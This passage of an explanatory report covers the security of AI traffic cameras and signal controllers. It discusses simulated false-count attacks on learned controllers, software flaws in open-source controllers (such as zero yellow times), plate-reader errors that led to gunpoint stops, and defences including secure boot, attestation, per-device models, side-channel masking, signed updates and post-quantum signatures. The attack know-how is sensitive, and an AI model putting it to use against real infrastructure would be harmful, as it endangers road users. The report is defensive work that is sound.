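Saleh and colleagues did not find a clear pattern of attacks doing the most harm when a road has no spare green time, as the queue example suggests they would. With 20 fake cars per lane, the attack added about 18 seconds to the average wait when traffic was 20% lighter than usual, 22 seconds in normal traffic and 18 seconds when it was 20% heavier.

### Does the attack cancel the benefit of smarter signals?

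False counts don't affect fixed-time control, but in the Cologne simulation its average wait was 38.9 seconds, compared with 27.2 seconds for the learned controller under an attack with 20 fake cars per lane. A better fixed-time plan might have narrowed the gap.

Another simulation had more mixed results. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the sensor readings that controllers received in a network of 12 junctions based on Jinan, China. The table shows average travel times under two types of attack at the higher strength tested. The random attack adds noise to the readings, and the targeted attack chooses changes that lead the controller to make worse decisions.

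| Controller | Random attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 428 s | 428 s |
| Advanced-CoLight (learned) | 497 s | 521 s |
| Advanced-MPLight (learned) | 435 s | 356 s |
| Advanced-MaxPressure (rule-based) | 321 s | – |

Advanced-CoLight did worse than fixed-time control under both attacks, although its results under the targeted attack varied widely between runs. Advanced-MPLight did much better under the targeted attack. The rule-based controller, which also depends on sensor readings, still did much better than fixed-time control under random noise. The effect of false detections therefore depends on how a controller uses detections as well as how much it relies on them.

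MDRC is a defence that estimates the true traffic state from the corrupted readings before the controller uses them. It cut travel time under the targeted attack from 521 to 286 seconds when Advanced-CoLight controlled the signals. However, it relies on another system to detect suspicious readings, and the researchers did not test that step.

CCAT describes a simulation of four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, in which fake vehicle counts quickly worsened a learned controller's performance but did not affect a fixed-time one. Raphael Stern, who led the research, calls fixed-time controllers "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". They resist false counts, but an intruder who gets into a networked one can still change its timing plan.

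| Study | Setting | How the false data entered |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yin and colleagues | Simulation | Messages from one vehicle |
| Li, Zhu and Feng | Presumably simulation | Messages from one fake vehicle |
| Saleh and colleagues | Simulation of a real junction | Messages about one road |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Simulation of 12 junctions | Altered sensor readings |
| CCAT | Simulation of four real junctions | Fake vehicle counts |

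None of these attacks took place at a real junction, and none entered through images. No published study appears to have altered what a camera sees and traced the effect on signal timing. An attacker working through images would have to create false detections that are labelled as cars, appear in the right lane and last long enough to count as a queue. In the tracker attacks described earlier, many of the false objects were labelled as chairs and umbrellas. An intruder who controls the node can send false counts directly, without having to fool the detector.

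Some newer systems control signals without counting vehicles. *VLALight* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses signal actions directly from the video of several roadside cameras. The model did better than earlier methods in tests with traffic data from three cities' road networks. Because such a model need not produce a list of vehicles, engineers would have less to compare with other sensors if an altered image misled it.

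### Checking the counts

False counts often contradict other information. Stern suggests that junctions share their counts. If one camera reports 40 cars heading for the next junction and only 10 arrive, the system can then flag the first count as suspect. Saleh and colleagues propose rejecting queues that grow faster than is physically possible. With one car arriving every six seconds on average, as in the queue example, 20 new cars within 10 seconds would be very suspicious. An attacker could add the false cars more slowly, which makes the attack harder to notice but delays its effect.

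*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, uses roadside sensors to check the messages from connected vehicles. This helps against vehicles that send false data, but if the roadside sensor is a hijacked camera, the check may reject accurate messages. An inductive loop or a radar would make a better second source than another camera of the same model, because a printed pattern can't fool either one.

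### Why false detections usually cause delay and not collisions

A false detection can normally affect only which permitted signal phase comes next and how long it lasts. In the Cologne simulation, all eight phases were free of conflicting traffic movements, and a three-second yellow preceded every change. The attacker could therefore make drivers wait but could not give two crossing roads a green light at the same time.

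The same division of work is possible with real equipment. Li, Liu and colleagues connected four roadside radars, an edge computer and a server to a commercial signal controller at a real junction. The server recommended phases, and the controller enforced the limits on phases and timing. In a run of just over nine hours, no recommendation fell outside the signal plan. The team did not attack the system, so the test shows only that it works in normal use.

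Many cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that checks the circuits feeding the lamps. It stores a list of greens that must never appear together. If it detects one of these combinations, it overrides the signal controller and usually sets the lights to flash. Many monitors also check that yellow lasts long enough. Because the monitor does not rely on the controller's software, an intruder can't simply command it over the network to accept a conflict. But an intruder who can provoke a conflict could use the monitor to force the junction into flashing mode, possibly until a technician resets it.

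If a camera fails, a controller can give its road a green light in every cycle or fall back to a fixed plan. This works best when the failure is obvious, as when a camera stops sending data or reports a car without interruption for an hour. A hijacked camera that reports believable numbers may never trigger the fallback. In the Cologne simulation, switching to the fallback would have led to a longer average wait than the attack did, but in Jinan it would have shortened trips under Advanced-CoLight.

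Delay can still put people at risk. A driver or pedestrian who waits too long may ignore the red light, and a queue can hold up an ambulance. Detections can also affect safety directly. Britain's Puffin crossings give pedestrians more time if a sensor detects them still on the road. If the sensor misses a slow walker, that person may lose the extra seconds, although the minimum crossing time still applies.

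### Flaws in the controller itself

*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes indirect attacks, which feed false data to a controller, from direct attacks, which take control of it. The paper describes indirect attacks as much more achievable because attackers have full access to their own vehicles, whereas roadside equipment usually sits behind a firewall. Roadside cameras weaken this distinction because people can physically reach them, yet they may be connected to the same protected network as the controller.

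Researchers have directly attacked real equipment. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) found security flaws in a US signal system and blamed them on "systemic failures by the designers". MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) reports that the team got into a wireless network of nearly 100 junctions with the road agency's permission. The security company IOActive (2014) warned of flaws in other traffic-control devices that could keep lights green or red for too long. The US Federal Highway Administration alerted road authorities to the Michigan findings in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) and urged them to secure the links between control centres and roadside equipment.

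Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, found 17 software flaws in three controllers with public source code: Open Controller, SCOPE and openTLC. Open Controller has run in field trials in Helsinki, and SCOPE ran at a junction in Orlando, Florida, in a field test documented in 2013. Gao and Liu ran the software on ordinary computers, without a signal cabinet or its conflict monitor.

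An attacker needs only permission to send detections to exploit four flaws, all in Open Controller. These flaws matter most for edge nodes, because a hijacked camera would have that permission.

| What the controller receives | What happens |
|---|---|
| A vehicle count that is not a number | The program stops |
| Uninterrupted detections on one road | A conflicting phase gets no green for 600 seconds |
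| A very brief request | The controller can lock up and leave other requests unserved |
| Requests for certain pairs of movements | The second green can start too early |

The second flaw shows how phantom vehicles can affect signals when the usual time limits fail. After Gao and Liu corrected the program, the waiting phase turned green after about 28 seconds. The last flaw could cause a collision. In one run, a green began with no gap, although the settings required one second, and two conflicting movements were both green for four samples of the recording. The test used ordinary requests, so real traffic could also cause the error. A working conflict monitor should catch overlapping greens but might miss some gaps that are slightly too short.

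Anyone who can reach the controller over the network can exploit four other flaws, at least in the configurations tested. SCOPE accepted a yellow time of zero without a password, and its lights then changed straight from green to red. A driver at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and moderate braking, so anyone closer than that would enter the junction on red. SCOPE also accepted settings that cut the total crossing time for pedestrians from 10 to 5 seconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second would cover only 6 metres in that time, instead of 12. A conflict monitor would probably not detect this, because conflicting signals are never green at the same time.

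SCOPE has its own safety check, a second program that compares its state with the first program's, but the check was faulty. In one test, the two programs' states differed in all 83 samples compared, but the controller still reported that everything was valid. When Gao and Liu shut down the second program, the first kept its light green instead of switching to red. A separate hardware monitor is therefore valuable even when the software checks itself.

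Seven of the 17 flaws, including this failure to react, appear without an attacker, either in ordinary operation or after a fault. openTLC, for instance, gave green to three pairs of crossing movements at once because its list of conflicts was incomplete. Access rules can't remove such errors, but they limit what a hijacked camera can do. When Gao and Liu gave an account permission only to send detections, Open Controller rejected the account's attempts to stop the program or control the lights.

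### Errors in reading licence plates

A plate reader compares each plate with a list of wanted cars and sends an alert if it finds a match. It has no equivalent of a traffic signal's conflict monitor, so whether an error leads to a police stop depends on people.

Rare errors can add up across many cameras. Suppose a camera reads 2,400 plates a day, about as many as the stolen Flock camera did, and gets 1% of them wrong. If one in 1,000 of those wrong readings matches a number on the list, the camera raises about nine false alerts a year, and 1,000 such cameras raise 24 a day. If one in 10,000 passing cars is wanted, the same 1,000 cameras also raise about 240 correct alerts a day. About one alert in 11 would then be false, too many for police to treat each alert as proof.

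In July 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a car reviewer who was test-driving a Range Rover. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that a Flock camera had wrongly marked the car as stolen. *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that the officers told the reviewer and his companion that Minneapolis police would have approached them with guns drawn.

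The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint after Flock camera misread* (2026) reports that an officer in Gunnison, Colorado, followed a car carrying a mother and two teenagers after a Flock alert based on a misread plate. The dispatcher checked the car twice and told the officer both times that it was not stolen, but the officer stopped it at gunpoint anyway. The police department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

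The human check has two steps. An officer should first compare the photograph with the number the software read, and the car's make and colour with those of the wanted car. The officer or a dispatcher should then look up the actual plate in current records before anyone stops the car. The first step catches most misreadings, and the second also catches an outdated list. In Gunnison, the records lookup gave the right answer, so a more accurate camera is only part of the remedy. The department also needs a rule that an alert alone does not justify a stop.

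Fines allow more time for checking because nobody has to act while the car is moving. A reviewer can compare the photograph with the registration record before sending the fine, which should catch most accidental errors. It should also catch a printed frame that makes the software read another person's number, because the real plate is still visible in the picture. This check is less certain to help if an intruder has altered the stored picture, which may be a concern with speed cameras that allow remote access, like those in Slovakia.

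A cloned plate, which copies the number of another car, is harder to catch because the camera reads it correctly. A reviewer can spot the fraud if the two cars differ in make or colour, but a careful offender copies the plate of a car that looks the same. Other sightings can then help reveal the clone. If cameras 100 kilometres apart record the same number within 20 minutes, a single car would have had to travel at least 300 km/h. If both cars stay in the same town, the sightings may not conflict, and the owner of the genuine car may have to prove that it was somewhere else.

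## Securing the device and its updates

A city can limit the harm from false detections at the signal controller, but it also needs to keep intruders out of its cameras. Firmware verification, model encryption and strong passwords make it harder to replace a camera's software, copy its model or use the camera to reach other equipment. They do not stop a printed pattern from hiding the person holding it, because the pattern reaches the model as part of an ordinary image.

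### Starting only genuine software

When a camera with secure boot starts, a small program in the chip's read-only memory checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. The supplier makes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and the camera checks it with the matching public key. Each program then checks the one after it, up to the operating system, and the camera stops if any check fails. In *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) call this sequence a chain of trust.

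Secure boot prevents an intruder from installing altered firmware that survives a restart. It doesn't repair flaws in genuine firmware, so the intruder may be able to break in again the same way. It also protects only the files whose signatures are checked during startup. If those checks end with the operating system, an intruder can still replace the model, so the supplier should sign the application and the model file too.

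Settings are harder to protect because owners need to change zones and thresholds themselves, but remote attestation can help. As each program or file loads, the camera records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The owner's server sends the camera a random number, and the camera returns the hashes and the number, signed with a key held in protected hardware. Since the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an answer recorded before the break-in. If the hashes include those of the settings files, the owner of 1,000 cameras could find the one whose confidence threshold someone has raised. However, the camera records each hash at loading, so attestation may not reveal a program that an intruder later changes in memory.

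Some camera makers cannot offer these checks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Keeping Security Algorithms Current Is Getting Harder*, many chips still lack a hardware root of trust, the unchangeable starting point that secure boot needs.

### Encrypted storage and protected models

Encryption does little good if the key is in the same storage as the data, as it was for much of the video in the stolen Flock camera. A safer design keeps the key in a chip that uses it without releasing it, so someone who copies the storage gets only encrypted data.

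A camera has to restart by itself after a power cut, so it can't wait for a PIN before it unlocks its data, as a phone can. A thief who takes the whole camera can therefore plug it in and let it unlock its own storage. The thief still needs a software flaw or a way to read the memory to get the decrypted model. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that protections for model files stop helping once the model is in the memory of a device that the attacker controls.

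A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the main operating system can't read, can close part of this gap by letting the model stay encrypted until it is inside. But most detectors run on a separate AI processor, which may lie outside the protected part. The designer then has to extend the protection to that processor, if the hardware allows it, or run the model on the slower main one. Protecting only a few layers takes less time but leaves the rest readable, and Qaiss and colleagues found that attacks on a model are more successful when the attacker has even part of it.

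An intruder who controls the main operating system can alter video frames before they reach the protected part and delete detection boxes from its output. They can also submit their own images and train a copy of the model on the results.

### Hiding the chip's electromagnetic signals

A model in a trusted execution environment still gives off electromagnetic signals when it runs. Attacks such as *BarraCUDA* combine huge numbers of recordings of these signals, all made with the same model parameters, so one defence is to keep changing the parameters.

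In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a defence on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip whose fixed functions rule out most earlier defences. They trained several versions of each protected layer, with different parameters but almost the same effect on accuracy. For every picture, the device picks one version of each protected layer at random. Three versions of each of ten layers would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

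To measure what still leaks, the researchers compared signals recorded while the chip processed one fixed input with signals recorded for random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f² / N_f + σ_r² / N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of recordings, for the fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions raises the variance but leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, so the score falls.

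The team protected the first two layers of an image classifier, EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, with three versions of each:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Time per picture | 19.5 ms | 62.0 ms |
| Model size | 5.46 MB | 5.69 MB |
| Training time per pass through the data | 42.3 s | 114.7 s |

The leakage score fell by 71.4% in the first layer and 48.8% in the second. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker would need about 12 times as many recordings to see the first layer's signal as clearly as before, and about four times as many for the second. The defence slows the chip from 51 pictures a second to 16. Much of the slowdown occurs because the chip can't skip calculations, so it computes all three versions of a convolutional layer and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

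A stronger setting, with eight versions of each layer in a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, hid more of the leak. Most of the second layer's signal fell below the threshold of 4.5, although the first layer's still reached 42. But this test used only 20,000 recordings. With the 100,000 that the team used in other tests of the same network, a score of 4.5 would become about 10. A score below the threshold therefore means that the leak is hard to see with the number of recordings tested, and a patient attacker can make millions.

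Most camera suppliers should add this defence after other protections. It makes sense if the model file is already unreadable and the model is valuable enough for someone to spend weeks attacking it in a laboratory. It does not stop an attacker from training an imitation on the camera's outputs.

### Giving each camera a different model

A supplier can also accept that someone will extract the model from one camera, and try to make it less useful against the others. Zhang and colleagues do this by altering the parameters slightly differently for each device. Their method, BMO, treats each row of weights w in a layer as a length m multiplied by a direction d:

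w = m · d, where d has length 1

It adds random noise to the largest numbers in the weights' direction, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies it by the original length. For example, the weights (3, 4) have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding noise of 0.05 and −0.05 gives (0.65, 0.75), which rescales to new weights of about (3.27, 3.78). The researchers argue that the lengths matter most for ordinary pictures, while the directions shape the boundaries between classes that adversarial examples exploit. Altering the weights this way doesn't require retraining the model.

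On average, 68.68% of the attacks made on one device's model failed on another's, compared with 22.32% for the best rival defence. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 97.54%, a loss of 1.08 percentage points. After conversion to 16-bit numbers, the share of failed attacks dropped to 59.63%. The protection depends heavily on which model the attacker has:

| Attacker's model | Model under attack | Attacks that failed, moderate noise | Attacks that failed, strongest noise |
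|---|---|---|---|
| One device's altered model | Another device's | 76.0% | 89.3% |
| One device's altered model | The supplier's original | 64.6% | 91.6% |
| The supplier's original | A device's altered model | – | 46.0% |

If the original model leaks, more than half of the attacks succeed even at the strongest setting. The supplier therefore has to make the altered copies on its own servers, because if each camera downloaded the original and added the noise itself, an attacker could keep the download. An attacker who collects several cameras might also average their models to reduce the noise. If the noise is independent across models, averaging 25 of them reduces it to about a fifth of the level in one model.

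The results probably overstate the protection for surveillance cameras. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, but almost any wrong answer would do for an intruder who wants to go unnoticed. They also tested only classifiers and digitally altered images, not detectors, printed patterns or the 8-bit numbers that most camera chips use.

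Giving each camera a different model also makes quality control harder. A supplier with 10,000 cameras would have 10,000 slightly different detectors and could test only a sample of them thoroughly. A few variants might be a reasonable compromise. With four variants divided evenly among the cameras, an attacker who extracts one model has an exact copy of the detector in only a quarter of them.

### Separate passwords and networks

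If every camera has its own random password and cryptographic key, a thief who reads them from one camera can't use them to log in to another. This doesn't help if an intruder steals the whole list of credentials from the owner's management server, so that server needs stronger protection than any single camera.

On an isolated network, a camera can contact only the few machines it needs, such as the video recorder and the update server. Outsiders can't reach its login page from the internet, and a hijacked camera can't attack other cameras directly. However, an intruder who takes over the recorder can still reach all the cameras.

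Someone who unplugs a roadside camera can also use its cable to connect to the city's network, so the equipment at the other end should require a cryptographic key before it accepts a device. At a junction, the signal controller should accept detections from the camera but no commands. A hijacked camera can still report cars that aren't there, so the limits on green times and the fallback plan remain necessary.

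### A safe update, step by step

To sign a firmware update, a camera supplier calculates the hash of the finished file and signs that hash together with the version number and the compatible camera types. Encryption Consulting's *Establishing a Firmware Signing Framework for CRA Compliance* recommends using an online key for everyday signing and a root key kept offline. If someone steals the online key, the supplier can use the root key to authorize a replacement.

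The camera downloads the file, recalculates its hash and checks the signature. It should check the stored copy it is about to run. Otherwise, an intruder could swap the file between the check and the installation.

An attacker who can send files to the camera could reinstall version 11, which also has a valid signature, and then exploit the old flaw. To prevent this, the camera stores the lowest version it will accept in a hardware counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 12, the camera rejects version 11.

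The camera installs the new software version in a second storage slot and keeps the old one in the first. After restarting, it checks that it can reach its server, that pictures arrive from the sensor and that the detector finishes on time. If these checks fail, it returns to the old version without a technician's visit. The second slot takes another 1.5 GB of storage for a system as large as the Flock camera's.

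Protection against old versions can stop a camera from recovering after a failed update. If the camera raises the counter before it knows that version 12 works, it can no longer return to version 11. It should therefore raise the counter only after version 12 has passed the checks. A camera that returns to version 11 still has the flaw that version 12 fixes, so it should report this to the owner.

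The owner or supplier then tries the update on a few cameras, including every chip type and some with poor mobile connections. If a fault affects a share p of the cameras, the chance that a random trial of n cameras reveals it is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an update causes a fault in one camera in 100, a trial on one camera has a 1% chance of finding it, a trial on 50 has a 39% chance, and a trial on 500 has a 99% chance. For a fleet of 10,000, 500 cameras, or 5%, is therefore a sensible size for the last trial before the update goes to the rest.

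If the trial goes well, the owner updates the rest of the fleet in batches, and the installation stops automatically when too many cameras report problems. With the second slot, a failed update interrupts detection for a few minutes instead of requiring a lane closure, so the owner can shorten the trial of an urgent update from weeks to a day or less.

### Updating the model

A model file needs a signature, a version check and a recovery slot, just as the firmware does. An attacker who can reinstall an old detector can reuse the printed patterns that fooled it. A new model can also fail in ways that firmware checks miss, because a camera that has stopped detecting cyclists still starts normally and delivers pictures on time.

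The supplier should test the exact quantized file that will run on the camera, on the same type of chip, because results from the full-precision version can be misleading. A useful test set would include ordinary scenes, night and rain scenes, printed patterns known to fool detectors, and images designed to produce thousands of detection boxes. For each group, the supplier can set a limit, such as a drop in accuracy of no more than two percentage points from the previous model.

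Cameras in the trial can temporarily run both the old and new models. Even a slow chip can do this if the new model analyses only one frame every few seconds. If the old model counts 1,000 cyclists in those frames and the new one counts 800, someone should check the images before the fleet switches over. The new model may have stopped counting motorcycles as bicycles, or it may be missing real cyclists.

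### The update system as a target

Signed updates protect the cameras from outsiders but make the supplier's signing system a valuable target for attackers. Someone who stole the signing key and gained access to the update server could install a harmful version on every camera at once. The cameras would accept it because a signature shows only which key approved a file, not whether the file is safe.

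The supplier can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder in the supplier's network could still send the module a harmful file to sign, so two employees should have to approve each release from separate computers. A large owner, such as a city, can also require its own signature as well as the supplier's. The city's technicians would then sign an update only after testing it themselves, and an intruder would have to break into two organisations.

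An attacker may also block updates, which could leave a camera running an old version for months with no sign that a newer one exists. To prevent this, the update server can send a signed message every day that states the latest version. If a camera hasn't received one for a week, it warns the owner.

Guilley, a specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, warns that a single signed shutdown command could disable every device unless each chip has its own identity. A command to erase a camera should therefore specify that camera's identity and work only once.

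### Replacing signature algorithms

All these checks depend on signatures that attackers can't forge, and a roadside camera may stay in use for more than a decade. In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. The statement shows that an algorithm can lose its safety margin during the life of a device, though not that anyone can forge a camera's firmware signature.

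Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that earlier research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though without a practical break. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The joint statement describes the newly found weaknesses as unrelated to that earlier research. Otto also writes that the US National Security Agency (NSA), in its advice of 2 December, stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength.

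A signature algorithm is easy to replace in an update program but hard to replace in secure boot. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) explains that the public key and the program that checks signatures at start-up are part of the boot code and can't be updated. The designer has to choose an algorithm that will last as long as the device, so NIST recommends the most conservative one available. Updates can use a separate key and algorithm that the supplier can change later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

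D'Onghia and Lioy compare the main candidates:

| Signature scheme | Based on | Signature size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Lattices | 2.4–4.6 kB | Newer mathematics, less studied |
| FN-DSA | Lattices | 0.7–1.3 kB | Needs precise floating-point hardware |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7.9–49.9 kB | Large signatures, slow signing |
| LMS and XMSS | Hash functions | 2.5–12 kB | The signer must keep track of used keys |

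They prefer the hash-based schemes for secure boot because cryptographers have studied hash functions for much longer. According to Encryption Consulting, the NSA currently favours LMS and XMSS for firmware. The largest signature, at about 50 kB, would add only 0.003% to the download of a 1.5 GB system file, but it may be awkward for the small memory available at the start of the boot process.

LMS builds a signature from chains of hashes. In simplified form, the signer starts with a secret number, applies the hash function H to it 15 times, and publishes the result. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the value after 6 steps. The camera applies H another 9 times and checks that the result matches the published value. Nobody can calculate the chain backwards, and a checksum prevents an attacker from moving forwards to a higher digit. But if the signer uses the same chains for two different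 messages, an attacker can combine the revealed values and may be able to forge a signature for a third message. Each set of chains is therefore a one-time key that must sign only one file.

A common size of LMS key can produce only 1,024 signatures. This limit affects the supplier, which signs the updates, but not the cameras, which only check signatures. A supplier that signs one update a month for each of five camera families uses 60 signatures a year, so the key would last about 17 years. If each of 10,000 cameras had its own model file, the supplier would run out of signatures during the first release. It could instead sign one list of the files' hashes.

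### What the law requires

Four recent sets of rules bear on cameras, but none covers every part of the problem.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty here | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws, provide security updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system robust and secure | Originally 2 August 2026, with a delay proposed |
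| UK product security law | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | Ban shared default passwords, publish the support period | Since 29 April 2024 |
| US directive BOD 26-02 | Federal civilian agencies | Remove unsupported devices at the network's edge | Issued 5 February 2026 |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. This duty also covers products already on the market. The duty to provide security updates applies only to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older ones if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The support period must normally be at least five years, and longer if people can expect to use the product for longer. A city that buys cameras in early 2027 therefore can't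 rely on the Act for updates and should put the support period in the contract.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that deals directly with printed patterns. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data and attacks on the model's confidentiality. High-risk uses include remote biometric identification and safety components in the management of road traffic. Article 15 will therefore usually apply to a camera that recognises faces at a distance, but probably not to one that only counts cars for statistics. A detector that extends a pedestrian's crossing time is harder to classify, because it is covered only if it counts as a safety component.

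In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. Buyers should check which date applies to their system, but they can ask for the results of robustness tests whatever the date.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires makers to say how long they will provide security updates but sets no minimum. It covers home cameras, including the same models when businesses buy them, but not cameras made only for roads.

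The American directive uses "edge" differently, to mean devices at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. A fact sheet from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways among them. ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* adds "IoT edge devices", which might include some cameras that connect directly to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to inventory listed devices and have a year, until February 2027, to replace those whose support had already ended.

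The directive doesn't bind cities, but they should still take note of it because many roadside cabinets contain a router with a mobile connection, which is the kind of device the directive addresses.

### Priorities for a city with old cameras

A city with little money should start with the measures that mainly take staff time. It has to find out which cameras, recorders and routers it owns, which software versions they run and when their support ends. Staff should disconnect any device that is reachable from the public internet from it the same day. They can then replace default and shared passwords, close unused remote-access services and look for unfamiliar accounts.

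Next, the city can move the cameras to a separate part of the network and allow only the necessary connections. For equipment too old to encrypt its own traffic, NIST describes placing a device called a gateway in front of it to handle the encryption. One gateway can protect several cameras in the same cabinet. At junctions, engineers should use the same visit to check that the conflict monitor works and that the controller falls back to a reasonable plan when a camera fails.

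The city should then install available updates, starting where the risk is highest. A second US directive, described in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), requires federal agencies to rank security updates by risk. A city can do the same by checking whether attackers already use the flaw that an update fixes, whether they can reach the device, and what the device controls. For example, it should fix a flaw in an exposed router that connects to 20 signal controllers before a more serious-looking flaw in an isolated camera that counts park visitors.

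Replacement is the most expensive option, so the city should start with the devices that pose the greatest risk. Suppose 120 cameras no longer receive updates and 20 of them influence traffic signals. The city should first replace unsupported routers, because they may expose every device behind them, and then replace those 20 cameras and any others whose readings lead to fines or police stops. Before protecting the remaining cameras, it should check whether it still needs them, because taking down an unused camera is cheaper than protecting it.

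The city can keep some of the remaining old cameras as plain video cameras and run the detector on a newer computer. If one computer serves eight cameras, 100 cameras need 13 computers. A computer in a locked room is harder to steal than a camera on a pole, and the city can update one model file for all eight cameras. The old cameras still have their flaws and could send altered video, so they have to stay on the isolated network.

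Contracts for new cameras should state the end-of-support date. They should also require signed firmware and model updates, a recovery slot, an update algorithm that the supplier can replace, and test results for the quantized model. Protection against electromagnetic attacks can wait until these basics are in place.

When staff take down a camera, they should erase its storage and revoke its passwords and keys. Otherwise, anyone who buys it second-hand could get the AI model, the recordings and a working login for the city's network.
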